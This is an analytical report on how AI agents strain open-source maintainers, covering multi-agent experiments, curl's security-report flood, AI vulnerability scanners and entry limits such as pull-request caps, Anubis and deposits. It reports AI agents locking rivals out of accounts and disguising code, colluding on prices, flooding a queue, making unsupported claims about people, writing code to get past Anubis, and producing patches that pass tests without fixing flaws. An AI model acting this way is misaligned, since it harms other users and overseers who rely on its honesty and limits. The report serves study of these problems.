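*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people but needed the same limited resource. It compared one agent shared by everyone with a team of separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. Across 77 scenarios, the agents had to share a computing budget, get code merged before a deadline, book urgent appointments at a full clinic, or arrange a group order or trip. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of these settings.

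| Setting and measure | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

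The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading its messages. The user's request had nearly always been sent to that agent, but the agent had seen it before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran the same orders without the block.

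The experiment on merging code is the most relevant to maintainers, although it had only three scenarios. Four agents each wanted a fix merged before a release, but the project couldn't test all the fixes in time. The separate agents didn't put the most valuable fixes first. When Paliskara and colleagues gave these agents the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent that dropped the least important fix, the group reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the shared agent did. Opus 5 did about as well without a lead agent, as long as it was given the priorities.

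These agents had the same relationship as senders competing for a maintainer's time, so the result suggests that a project could reduce wasted submissions by publishing a list of what it most wants, in a form agents can read. Such a list would work less well with senders who ignore it or exaggerate. Even in these experiments, where nobody had told the agents to deceive, an AI judge found at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' group orders. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones.

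Agents competing for a queue can also flood it without any outside attacker. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that tried to submit jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### When the goals are incompatible

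Anthropic also tested agents whose goals directly conflicted. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. During the four-hour runs, the agents often concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of accounts and disguised their own code.

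Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and the outcomes varied greatly. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their instructions to one another and asked for a person to decide. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Even some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

This experiment comes closest to a contest between opposed parties, but the agents shared a machine on which each could disable the others, so they had far more power over each other than a sender normally has over a maintainer. A stranger's agent can submit code, argue or publish a blog post, but it can't lock a maintainer out unless the project has made a mistake like Cline's. The agents' goals were also harder to reconcile because only one language could win, whereas a maintainer and a sender can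 both be satisfied if the sender improves the code.

A truce between agents isn't always good for everyone else. Anthropic had agents run competing shops and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Collusion between a sender's agent and a receiver's agent is still a concern, but none of the cases that maintainers reported involved it. Both agents would need to gain something from colluding. A project could accidentally create that incentive by judging its reviewing agent on how many pull requests it cleared, because both agents would then benefit from quick approval.

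## When the flood is accurate: security reports to curl

A spam filter or triage bot saves work by finding submissions to reject. That would have helped curl in 2025, when many of the security reports it received described flaws that didn't exist. It has been much less useful since spring 2026, because most reports now describe something real.

Daniel Stenberg founded curl thirty years ago and still leads its development. He estimates it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. He has written about the security reports at every stage, so curl has one of the fullest public records of a flood. Most of that record is his own account, but the project also publishes the reports once it has dealt with them.

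### From invented flaws to real ones

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). They came through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws privately, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them.

Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts a talk in which Stenberg described one of the worst reports. The sender claimed to have found a way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, and included the output of a debugging session. The function named in the report did not exist, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on it. About one report in six used to identify a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only about one in 20 or 30 did.

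curl first tried to discourage the senders. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, and after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting to it. It banned some reporters, who could open a new account the next day. Shaming people publicly helped a little. Finally curl ended its bounty, which had paid from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. The payments stopped on 1 February 2026, and curl moved its security reporting to GitHub at the same time.

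The flow soon "dried out substantially", as Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). But GitHub's reporting system didn't suit the team, partly because it had no way to publish invalid reports or label them. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and hardly any were fabricated. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, at least as high as before the AI-written reports began. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, the same number curl had received over two months two years earlier. In October, curl received about ten a day for roughly a week (*Daniel's week*, 24 October).

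| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 1 in 6 |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | 3 or 4 a week in September | 1 in 20 or 30 |
| April and May 2026 | About 1 a day, with a peak of 18 | 15 to 16% in April |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published |

### What caused the change

The move to GitHub is the easiest explanation to rule out. If it had kept careless senders away, they should have come back when curl returned to HackerOne, but they mostly didn't. The move may still partly explain why February was quiet.

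Ending the bounty could explain why the fabricated reports stopped, since people who only wanted money no longer had a reason to write. But removing a reward should reduce reports of every kind, so the bounty's end can't explain why accurate reports increased. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty also described a 600% increase in such reports. Stenberg had posted on 4 February that, on early evidence, ending the bounty might not make much difference.

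Better models would explain both the accuracy and the volume. A person who asks a model to find a flaw in curl and forwards the answer unread may now be forwarding a correct report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. When Stenberg asked other maintainers what they were seeing, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision to drop its bounty that winter wouldn't explain the same trend across those other projects.

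Better models were probably the main cause, and the lack of a bounty may have helped keep the worst senders away. Publicity added to the load later. Aisle (2026), the security company that found flaws in OpenSSL, traces a wave of reports to Stenberg's post of 11 May about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found only one vulnerability in curl. The rate of reports had already doubled by April, so the post can't have started the increase, but the day with 18 reports came three days after the post.

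Senders could gain public credit as well as money. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, and the entry can name the finder. Aisle advertises how many vulnerabilities it has found in curl.

### Why filtering saves so little

Over the year to November, about 15% of the reports described vulnerabilities and about 43% described ordinary bugs. A maintainer would want to know about nearly 60% of the reports, then, so the pass-through rate can't fall much below 0.6. At one report a day, a perfect filter would still leave about four a week, as many as curl received in total in September 2025.

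No available filter comes close to that. An agent can run the test program that comes with a report and confirm that curl misbehaves, but most reports would pass this check. The maintainers have to decide whether the misbehaviour could harm anyone and how badly. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at judging this, and that human reporters are too.

Accurate reports can also take longer to judge. A maintainer can drop a report once they find that the function it describes doesn't exist. If the report is correct, someone has to work out how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. Stenberg writes in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing each report takes hours to days. He adds that better reports take more time and that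 the fix itself is usually quick.

Many reports now save work by including a program that reliably triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest things for a reporter to produce. But the reports are also repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Curl also gets detailed duplicates because many people use the same tools.

### "Ignore the slop"

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says he doesn't call these reports slop because they are typically correct. He argues that ignoring them, as people who object to AI often tell him to do, would leave real flaws in software that people depend on. The project has no legal duty to fix anything, but it has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support contracts that include secure releases. It also couldn't discard only the AI-assisted reports, because all of the hundreds it had received in the preceding months involved AI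 in some way.

That autumn, curl received a report of a high-severity flaw that Anthropic had found. The project had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would come a few weeks early because of the new one. During some HTTP/2 uploads, curl kept using a piece of memory after freeing it, which can let an attacker who controls the memory's new contents make the program do something unintended. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) calls the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time and praises the report.

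curl had, however, ignored every report for a month that summer. From 1 July to 3 August the project accepted none, apart from promising continued support to paying customers. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers took time off and worked on features they had neglected. He expected a backlog of reports to arrive in August, but on 14 August the *Daniel's week* email still described the flow as rather low. (It also mentioned one fabricated report, whose sender curl banned.)

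When the pause ended, nobody knew of any harm to users, though Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to tell. A serious flaw reported on 2 July would have waited a month, and attackers could have used the same tools to find it in the meantime. A short pause is therefore a risk, but it may be worth taking when the alternative is exhausted maintainers, since real flaws still get assessed afterwards.

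### Forty-five findings in one email

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg thought joining could be useful because Anthropic had found the serious flaw, as he explains in the *Daniel's week* email of 14 November. A fellow maintainer enrolled curl at the end of October.

Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one vulnerability medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg used scripts and a lot of manual work to turn the 45 into separate public reports, which he spread over several days to avoid overloading the team.

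Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A defending agent that applied patches without a person's approval could have added that vulnerability to curl.

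Still, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, and Stenberg calls the scanner's reports high quality. But it labelled nearly all of them vulnerabilities, which curl gives top priority, and most were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed and nobody had analysed the other 23. Another 25 findings, all of low severity, came in early December, and the maintainers put them off until after their next release.

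curl had asked for this, and the scan did improve the code. Stenberg also thinks that somebody else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately, in which case the scanner brought forward some work that was coming anyway. But a maintainer who signs up for a scanner in the hope of having less to do will be disappointed, at least at first. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

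### Sharing the work and raising the bar

By the time the scanner's email arrived, curl had changed how it handles security reports. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and only more serious flaws stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be rated below high severity.

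Maintainers label each new report as awaiting assessment, then replace the label with a verdict. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to comment on a report or argue against a verdict. Outsiders can also propose fixes and help write the advisories.

Stenberg concedes that none of this reduces the work each report needs, but he hopes more people will share that work. The drawback is that attackers learn of minor flaws earlier, before most users can install a fix. Someone might also publish a serious flaw by mistake, though he considers this risk small because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

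The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many AI-assisted reports describe combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and curl now tends to treat these as ordinary bugs, which need no CVE or advisory. This change probably saves the most work per report. But a reporter can appeal within the CVE system, and if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another body will issue one. So curl can't entirely control who gets credit for a CVE, even though it could cancel its own bounty.

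In the same month, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Contributors had been sending AI-written explanations of changes that Stenberg suspects some of them didn't understand.

### How many reported flaws get fixed

Other projects have similar backlogs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws found through Project Glasswing, which uses the company's strongest models to search important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger as it stood on 2 November, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger listed 7,349 findings, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the rest, 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 had not yet been sent, and 217 were fixed. By this count,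 maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

That figure is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including maintainers who never answered the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may have encouraged its harsher reading.

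Even 12% is low, but many of the reports were recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), more than 4,600 of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September. Only 15 more fixes appeared in the same period. The ledger clearly misses some fixes, so the true number must be higher, though probably still far below the number of new reports. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, maintainers have already fixed some of the flaws counted as duplicates.

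The wait begins at Anthropic, where in October people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic had sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, and those maintainers now do the checking. In an example from the company Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's slides, scanning one large business application cost $315, and reviewing the findings would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time.

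KIberblick also runs a small scanning service, which checks every finding and prepares proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That is about eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap. More careful checking probably explains some of it. But KIberblick is describing its own work on projects it chose, and maintainers may have had its reports for longer.

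### Whether the flaws will run out

There is some hope that the flood will ease, because many of the flaws that agents are finding have been in the code for years, and once someone fixes them they are gone. Stenberg relays a suggestion that the flood may level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge amounts of odd input to see what breaks it. In his October slides, he says that it will probably slow down eventually.

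Suppose developers fix f flaws a month and introduce i new ones through ordinary changes, and each fix has a probability k of creating another flaw. The stock of flaws shrinks only if

f(1 − k) > i

Reports wouldn't stop even if the old flaws ran out. They would continue at roughly the rate at which developers made new mistakes.

curl changes quickly enough for this to matter. The release notes collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* show 525 commits in the ten weeks before the September release, which came with ten CVEs. If one commit in 500 introduced a vulnerability, that would add about one flaw and the fixes would be well ahead. If one in 50 did, the new flaws would cancel out the fixes. Nobody knows the real rate, because people may not discover today's mistakes for years.

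Better tools also add to the flaws that people can find, even when the code hasn't changed, so an empty list from one tool is weak evidence that the code is clean. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. A day later he reported that Aisle's system had sent 29 findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of them became CVEs. Aisle is promoting its product, but the counts of zero and 29 are Stenberg's. The serious HTTP/2 flaw came to light in the following weeks, and in November Anthropic, whose model had found nothing more in August, sent its 45 findings.

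The CVE counts are inconclusive too. The *Daniel's week* email of 9 October, five days before that month's release, reported 24 pending vulnerabilities, a record for curl, after a cycle of only six weeks. That is about four a week, compared with one a week in the previous cycle, which included the July pause. The 5 December email gives 19 for the eight-week cycle that ends on 9 December, or about 2.4 a week. This could be the start of a decline, but during those weeks curl also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

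Severity may be a better sign. According to Stenberg's slides, new findings tend to be less serious. The scanner's results fit that trend, but the HTTP/2 flaw doesn't. If the trend holds, reports may keep coming for years but each matter less, which would make it easier for curl to let some of them wait.

### Whether agents can write the fixes

If agents could fix flaws as easily as they find them, f would rise and maintainers would have less to do. So far there is little evidence that they can. In February, Stenberg said that the patches AI tools proposed were never good. By November, some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

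In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches closed only part of the flaw, others passed the tests without removing the cause, and a few subtly changed what the program did. The researchers had expected the models to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, but the results were even worse.

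These were deliberately hard cases, and stronger models have appeared since. Minor flaws like most of curl's should be easier to patch. But a patch that passes the tests without fixing the cause is especially hard for a maintainer to catch, because they have to understand the flaw to see that it remains. Stenberg also describes researchers who give each newly published fix to their models to look for whatever the fix missed, so a weak patch soon leads to another report.

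Assessing a report takes far longer than fixing the flaw, so faster patching would help curl less than one might expect. The project may gain more from preventing new flaws. It uses AI tools to review changes before merging them, though a person still approves every change. The project has also had a record number of new contributors in 2026, many apparently helped by AI, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their work.

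Agents may be able to help curl's maintainers soonest by adapting finished fixes to older versions, as Vercel's factory already does for its own software. The maintainers are backporting 43 patches to three older branches for the December release.

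## Limiting, pricing and closing entry

curl's limit of two open pull requests per contributor applies before anyone has read a line of the code. Rules like this, which restrict or price submissions regardless of what they contain, are entry limits. Nobody can get past one by planting instructions in the text, because no model reads the text. But a filter at least aims to turn away only bad work, whereas an entry limit affects everyone it covers.

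### Caps

In June 2026, GitHub added a standard setting that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests each person without write access can have open in a project at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Contributors who reach the limit have to close one, or get one merged, before they open another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a bypass list. In August, GitHub announced that an organisation could set one cap for all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

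Pull requests that a person's agents open count towards that person's limit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that contributors allowed only a few pull requests have to decide which of their changes matter most before a maintainer sees any of them. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source AI agent project, says there that the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again, though GitHub chose favourable comments to publish.

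A cap limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once, so the number they can send depends on how quickly earlier ones are closed. With a cap of three and a month's wait for a decision, a contributor can send three a month. Raskin and colleagues report that maintainers closed the typical "slop" pull request in about six and a half hours. At that speed, the same cap allows 11 a day. If a defending agent closed junk within ten minutes, it would allow more than 400 a day. A cap therefore restrains senders most where review is slow, but there it also blocks good contributors who already have three changes waiting.

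Apache DataFusion, the data-query engine that Lamb helps maintain, adopted a cap of three pull requests per account in 2026 as its backlog grew. One account had opened 12 in under three hours. The cap prevents that, but Lamb reports that the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. The cap doesn't affect people who send only one pull request each, and 200 of them can still fill a queue.

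On 1 December the backlog was still growing, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. The backlog alone can't show whether the cap worked, because the queue might have grown faster without it and DataFusion's maintainers also made other changes. They asked agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, began using a script to find unusually prolific authors, and closed those authors' pull requests more readily when questions went unanswered.

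Another change made contributors supply the computing capacity for automated tests. DataFusion used to run these tests on capacity shared by the Apache Software Foundation's projects, and on some autumn days a test took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers now have the tests run in contributors' own copies of the project, using the contributors' computing allowances. Waits in the main project fell to minutes. This reduces the load on the shared machines, but a person still has to read the code.

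The easiest way around a cap is to open more accounts or send a few pull requests to each of many projects. Lamb found several accounts that had submitted to more than 20 projects in 30 days. GitHub concedes that a cap on one project doesn't stop people who send pull requests to hundreds, and says it is exploring controls that would work across projects.

The bypass list is another weak point, because an attacker who takes over an exempt account also gets its exemption. For that reason, Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, left the list empty when setting a cap for GRASS, a mapping program. The project's closest outside collaborators therefore face the same limit as strangers, at least until they object.

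### Postage paid in computing time

A price might discourage bulk senders without limiting how many submissions each sender can make. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), first presented in 1992, proposed that instead of charging money for email, a system could require the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, is the best-known version. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with different numbers, and runs each combination through a standard scrambling function (a hash) until the result starts with enough zeros. Finding a number that works takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one. Including the address stops a spammer from using the same solution for every recipient.

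How hard should the puzzle be? In 2004, Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, began with a spammer who buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make another $1 a day from it. Spammers then charged about 0.005 cents a message. They had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that advertisers of high-profit goods could afford that price again. At 0.1 cents, a machine earns $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. To keep it from sending more, each puzzle must take

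86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

An ordinary computer sent about 60 messages a day, far below 2,000. Even if spammers buy machines that solve puzzles four times as fast, the limit is still about eight times what an average person needs.

But spammers could also hijack other people's computers, as Storm's operators later did, and leave the owners to pay for the electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million hijacked machines. The world was sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so cutting spam to 1% of that meant 250 million spam messages, or 250 for each machine. Each puzzle must then take

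86,400 / 250 = 346 seconds

That is nearly six minutes per message, and the limit is only about four times the average person's use. Of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. People also send mail in bursts, whereas a hijacked machine can work all night. When Laurie and Clayton looked at mail sent per hour, they found that their two limits would have inconvenienced 5% and 13% of legitimate users.

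Laurie and Clayton's figures for spam prices and hijacked machines were rough. Their argument holds even if those figures are far off, because postage works only if honest and dishonest senders differ by a factor of thousands, and they differed by a factor of four to eight. Exempting known correspondents would help, but Laurie and Clayton expected such a system to be complicated and fragile.

### Anubis

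In 2025 many websites started using the same idea against AI crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Anubis, a free tool by the programmer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the page loads. At the usual setting the hash must start with four zeros in base 16, which takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. By default, one solution gives access for a week.

The hashing that the Anubis tool requires for access to a website takes very little computation. In August 2025, Ormandy's *Anubis* assumed that 11,508 websites used the tool, one for each person who had starred it on GitHub. A small machine that Google offers free could test about two million hashes a second, enough to earn a week's access to all of those websites in six minutes.

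The puzzle delays people more than crawlers. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) reports that a purpose-built program solves it in about 1.3 milliseconds and a browser in about 130, and that someone visiting a site waits one to five seconds in all, or longer on an old phone. If people solved ten million of these puzzles a day, a hypothetical figure, and lost two seconds each time, they would lose about 230 person-years every year. Zakaria calls the result a "regressive tax" because it falls most heavily on those with the weakest devices.

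But Anubis can work very well. Connor Tumbleson runs a small site with statistics for the video game Halo Infinite, and in June 2026 its traffic jumped from 50,000 requests a day to 4 million. *Anubis* (2026), on the blog Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, reports that in about the first six hours after he installed the tool, it issued roughly 468,000 challenges, visitors solved 1,479 of them, and the load on the server fell sharply.

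Anubis worked mainly as a test of whether the visitor was using a real browser. Its puzzle takes so little computing that the work of solving it can't have kept those bots out. Most of them probably never tried it. Duke University Libraries' *Impact of bots* (2025) gives the likely reason: bots tend not to run JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, which a visitor needs to solve the puzzle.

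AI agents use real browsers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested Anubis on purpose-built websites in January and February 2026. Anubis blocked three simple scraping programs but let through all three browser-automation tools and all six AI web agents. When Zakaria's AI assistant was asked to read a Linux mailing list protected by Anubis, it wrote a program to get past the protection.

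Iaso's response, described in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, is an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing. Memory speeds differ less between machines than processor speeds do, so this should narrow the gap between a crawler's fast program and a visitor's phone. It won't stop a crawler from solving one puzzle and then reading a site for days. The puzzle is likely to work even less well against submissions, because an agent that can write a patch can usually run a browser too.

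### Deposits

Computing time is also an impractical way to charge for a pull request, because a pull request can be worth much more than a spam message. The sender in the earlier example stands to gain $100 and has an agent that writes a fix for 50 cents. With a 10% chance of success, each attempt earns $9.50 on average, so only a charge above $9.50 would deter the sender. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day for a machine, the puzzle would have to run for more than nine and a half days.

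Charging a fee is simpler, but a flat fee costs the careful contributor as much as the careless one. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed a refundable deposit called an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, which a stranger must put at risk to get a first message delivered. In the plan Van Alstyne described in BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, the recipient would collect a few cents for each unwanted message.

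The table shows what the same sender would earn on average per pull request under an $11 fee and under an $11 bond, assuming the project returns the bond only if it accepts the work.

| Chance of acceptance | No charge | $11 fee | $11 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.50 | −$1.50 | −$0.40 |
| 50% | $49.50 | $38.50 | $44.00 |
| 90% | $89.50 | $78.50 | $88.40 |

Both charges deter the sender with a 10% chance, but the fee costs the best sender $11, while the bond costs that sender only $1.10 on average. The bond works by using senders' own judgment of how good their submissions are, which the receiver can't see.

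An earlier version of the paper, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), argues that in some cases the bond leaves recipients better off than a perfect filter that costs nothing. A filter can only block a message that wastes the recipient's time, whereas a bond lets a sender who badly wants to be heard pay for that time, which may benefit both.

A bond system depends on recipients being honest about which messages were unwelcome. A project that keeps the bonds from rejected work earns more by rejecting more. It could return the bond for any serious attempt, but then someone has to judge which attempts are serious, and the project was trying to avoid that work. A fraudster could also set up an attractive-looking project just to collect bonds. John Levine, on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, predicted that people would hate such a system because it would be "a non-stop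 source of fraud and scams".

Newcomers would also bear most of the cost. A person who doesn't yet know a project's standards might have a 50% chance of losing the $11, which is an expected loss of $5.50, and $11 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. Perhaps for these reasons, charging senders has stayed mostly theoretical in open source. Treude and Baltes found six kinds of response in their 50 documents, and charging senders is not one of them.

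A project can, however, ask senders to do useful work. AutoGPT's pull request template includes a test plan, and its wording prompts many agents to start the program and try the change. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the team now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, though it does get ones that don't fit its plans. Tindle sees the testing as an advantage: "It's basically somebody else paying for your compute." Unlike solving a hash puzzle, the testing is useful to the project, but a maintainer still can't tell from it whether anyone needs the change.

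### Vouching and reputation

Ghostty's maintainers close pull requests from anyone they haven't vouched for, and the project's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has built a tool called Vouch for running this kind of system. Because maintainers vouch for people, an agent can't earn their approval just by producing a plausible patch. But someone has to get to know each newcomer first, which also takes attention, and people who are shy, busy or unknown in the field may never ask. A vouched contributor can still start submitting agent output they haven't read later on, but they would then risk their reputation, as senders do with email authentication.

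AutoGPT uses a lighter check. Contributors must sign a licence agreement, which gives the project the right to use their code, by logging in to GitHub through a browser on a separate website. If the author doesn't sign within a week, the project closes the pull request and invites them to reopen it after signing. At tldraw, Ruiz saw large AI-written pull requests stall because their authors hadn't signed a similar agreement.

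Signing takes an honest contributor a few minutes. Tindle says agents are bad at it, but the web-agent tests suggest that some could manage the clicking. The main obstacle is that few people want to give an agent a browser logged in to their GitHub account. The signature therefore shows that the account's owner was paying some attention or was willing to take that risk, but not that they read the code.

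Track records are easier to fake. People copied other contributors' pull requests to collect OpenClaw's merge badges, and the maintainers then had to work out which copy was the original. Employers look at these records too. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes an account that had shown almost no activity since late 2018 and then sent three pull requests in which Claude had correctly fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. Neil closed all three without comment, partly to avoid making the contributor list "a reward for asking a robot to fix typos".

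That case shows a risk in GitHub's plan to let contributors past a cap automatically if, for example, their account is old enough or they have already had a pull request merged in the project. The typo-fixer's account was at least seven years old, and one merged fix would have met the second condition. Once a merged typo fix is enough for an exemption, maintainers should expect many more typo fixes.

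### Projects that refuse outside code

The strictest entry limit is to take no code from strangers. SQLite, a widely used database, has long worked this way and accepts bug reports instead. In 2026, several projects that used to welcome patches stopped accepting them. tldraw did so in January as a temporary measure, but its repository still had a notice in July saying it was not accepting contributions. The repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes no outside code either. Ladybird, a web browser under development, stopped in June and closed all open public pull requests.

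Ruiz argues that if code is easy to write and bad code is hard to tell from good, outside code is probably worth less than nothing, while reports, discussion and ideas keep their value. Years ago he submitted code to add new arrowheads to Excalidraw, a drawing program. The maintainers closed the submission and pointed him to a discussion, where the real problem turned out to be how users should pick an arrowhead. After several rounds of design, writing the final code was "almost ceremonial". An agent can now write that code for anyone, so Ruiz asks why a maintainer would want a stranger to do it.

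Suppose it costs maintainers $30 to judge a stranger's patch and $5 to read an idea. If they like the idea, their own agent writes the code for $2 and they check it for $15, which is less than for a stranger's patch because they know the agent and set its task. Each idea then costs them an average of $6.70 if they pursue one in ten, or $18.60 if they pursue eight in ten. These invented figures make ideas look slightly better than they are, because a maintainer can reject some patches from the title alone. Most of the saving comes from turning ideas down before there is any code to read. If the agent's code took as much checking as a stranger's, there would be no saving once the maintainers pursued more than about three-quarters of the ideas.

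Ladybird's reasons have more to do with trust. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) writes that a substantial patch is no longer a reasonable sign of good faith. A browser handles untrusted material from the whole internet, so one well-hidden flaw would be enough for an attacker. Ladybird's developers use AI every day, but they want the people who introduce a change to answer for it. Documenso makes a similar case for its document-signing software in *Why we're pausing external pull requests*, and adds that stricter review wouldn't help because the more sophisticated attacks are built to survive it.

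Some projects turn rejected code into suggestions. Flue, an agent-building framework from Astro's creator, Fred Schott, automatically closes every outside pull request and converts it into an issue or a discussion. MacManus compares this to treating requests as sales leads. Ladybird won't do this because Kling doesn't want a "shadow contribution system" to develop in issues, comments or email.

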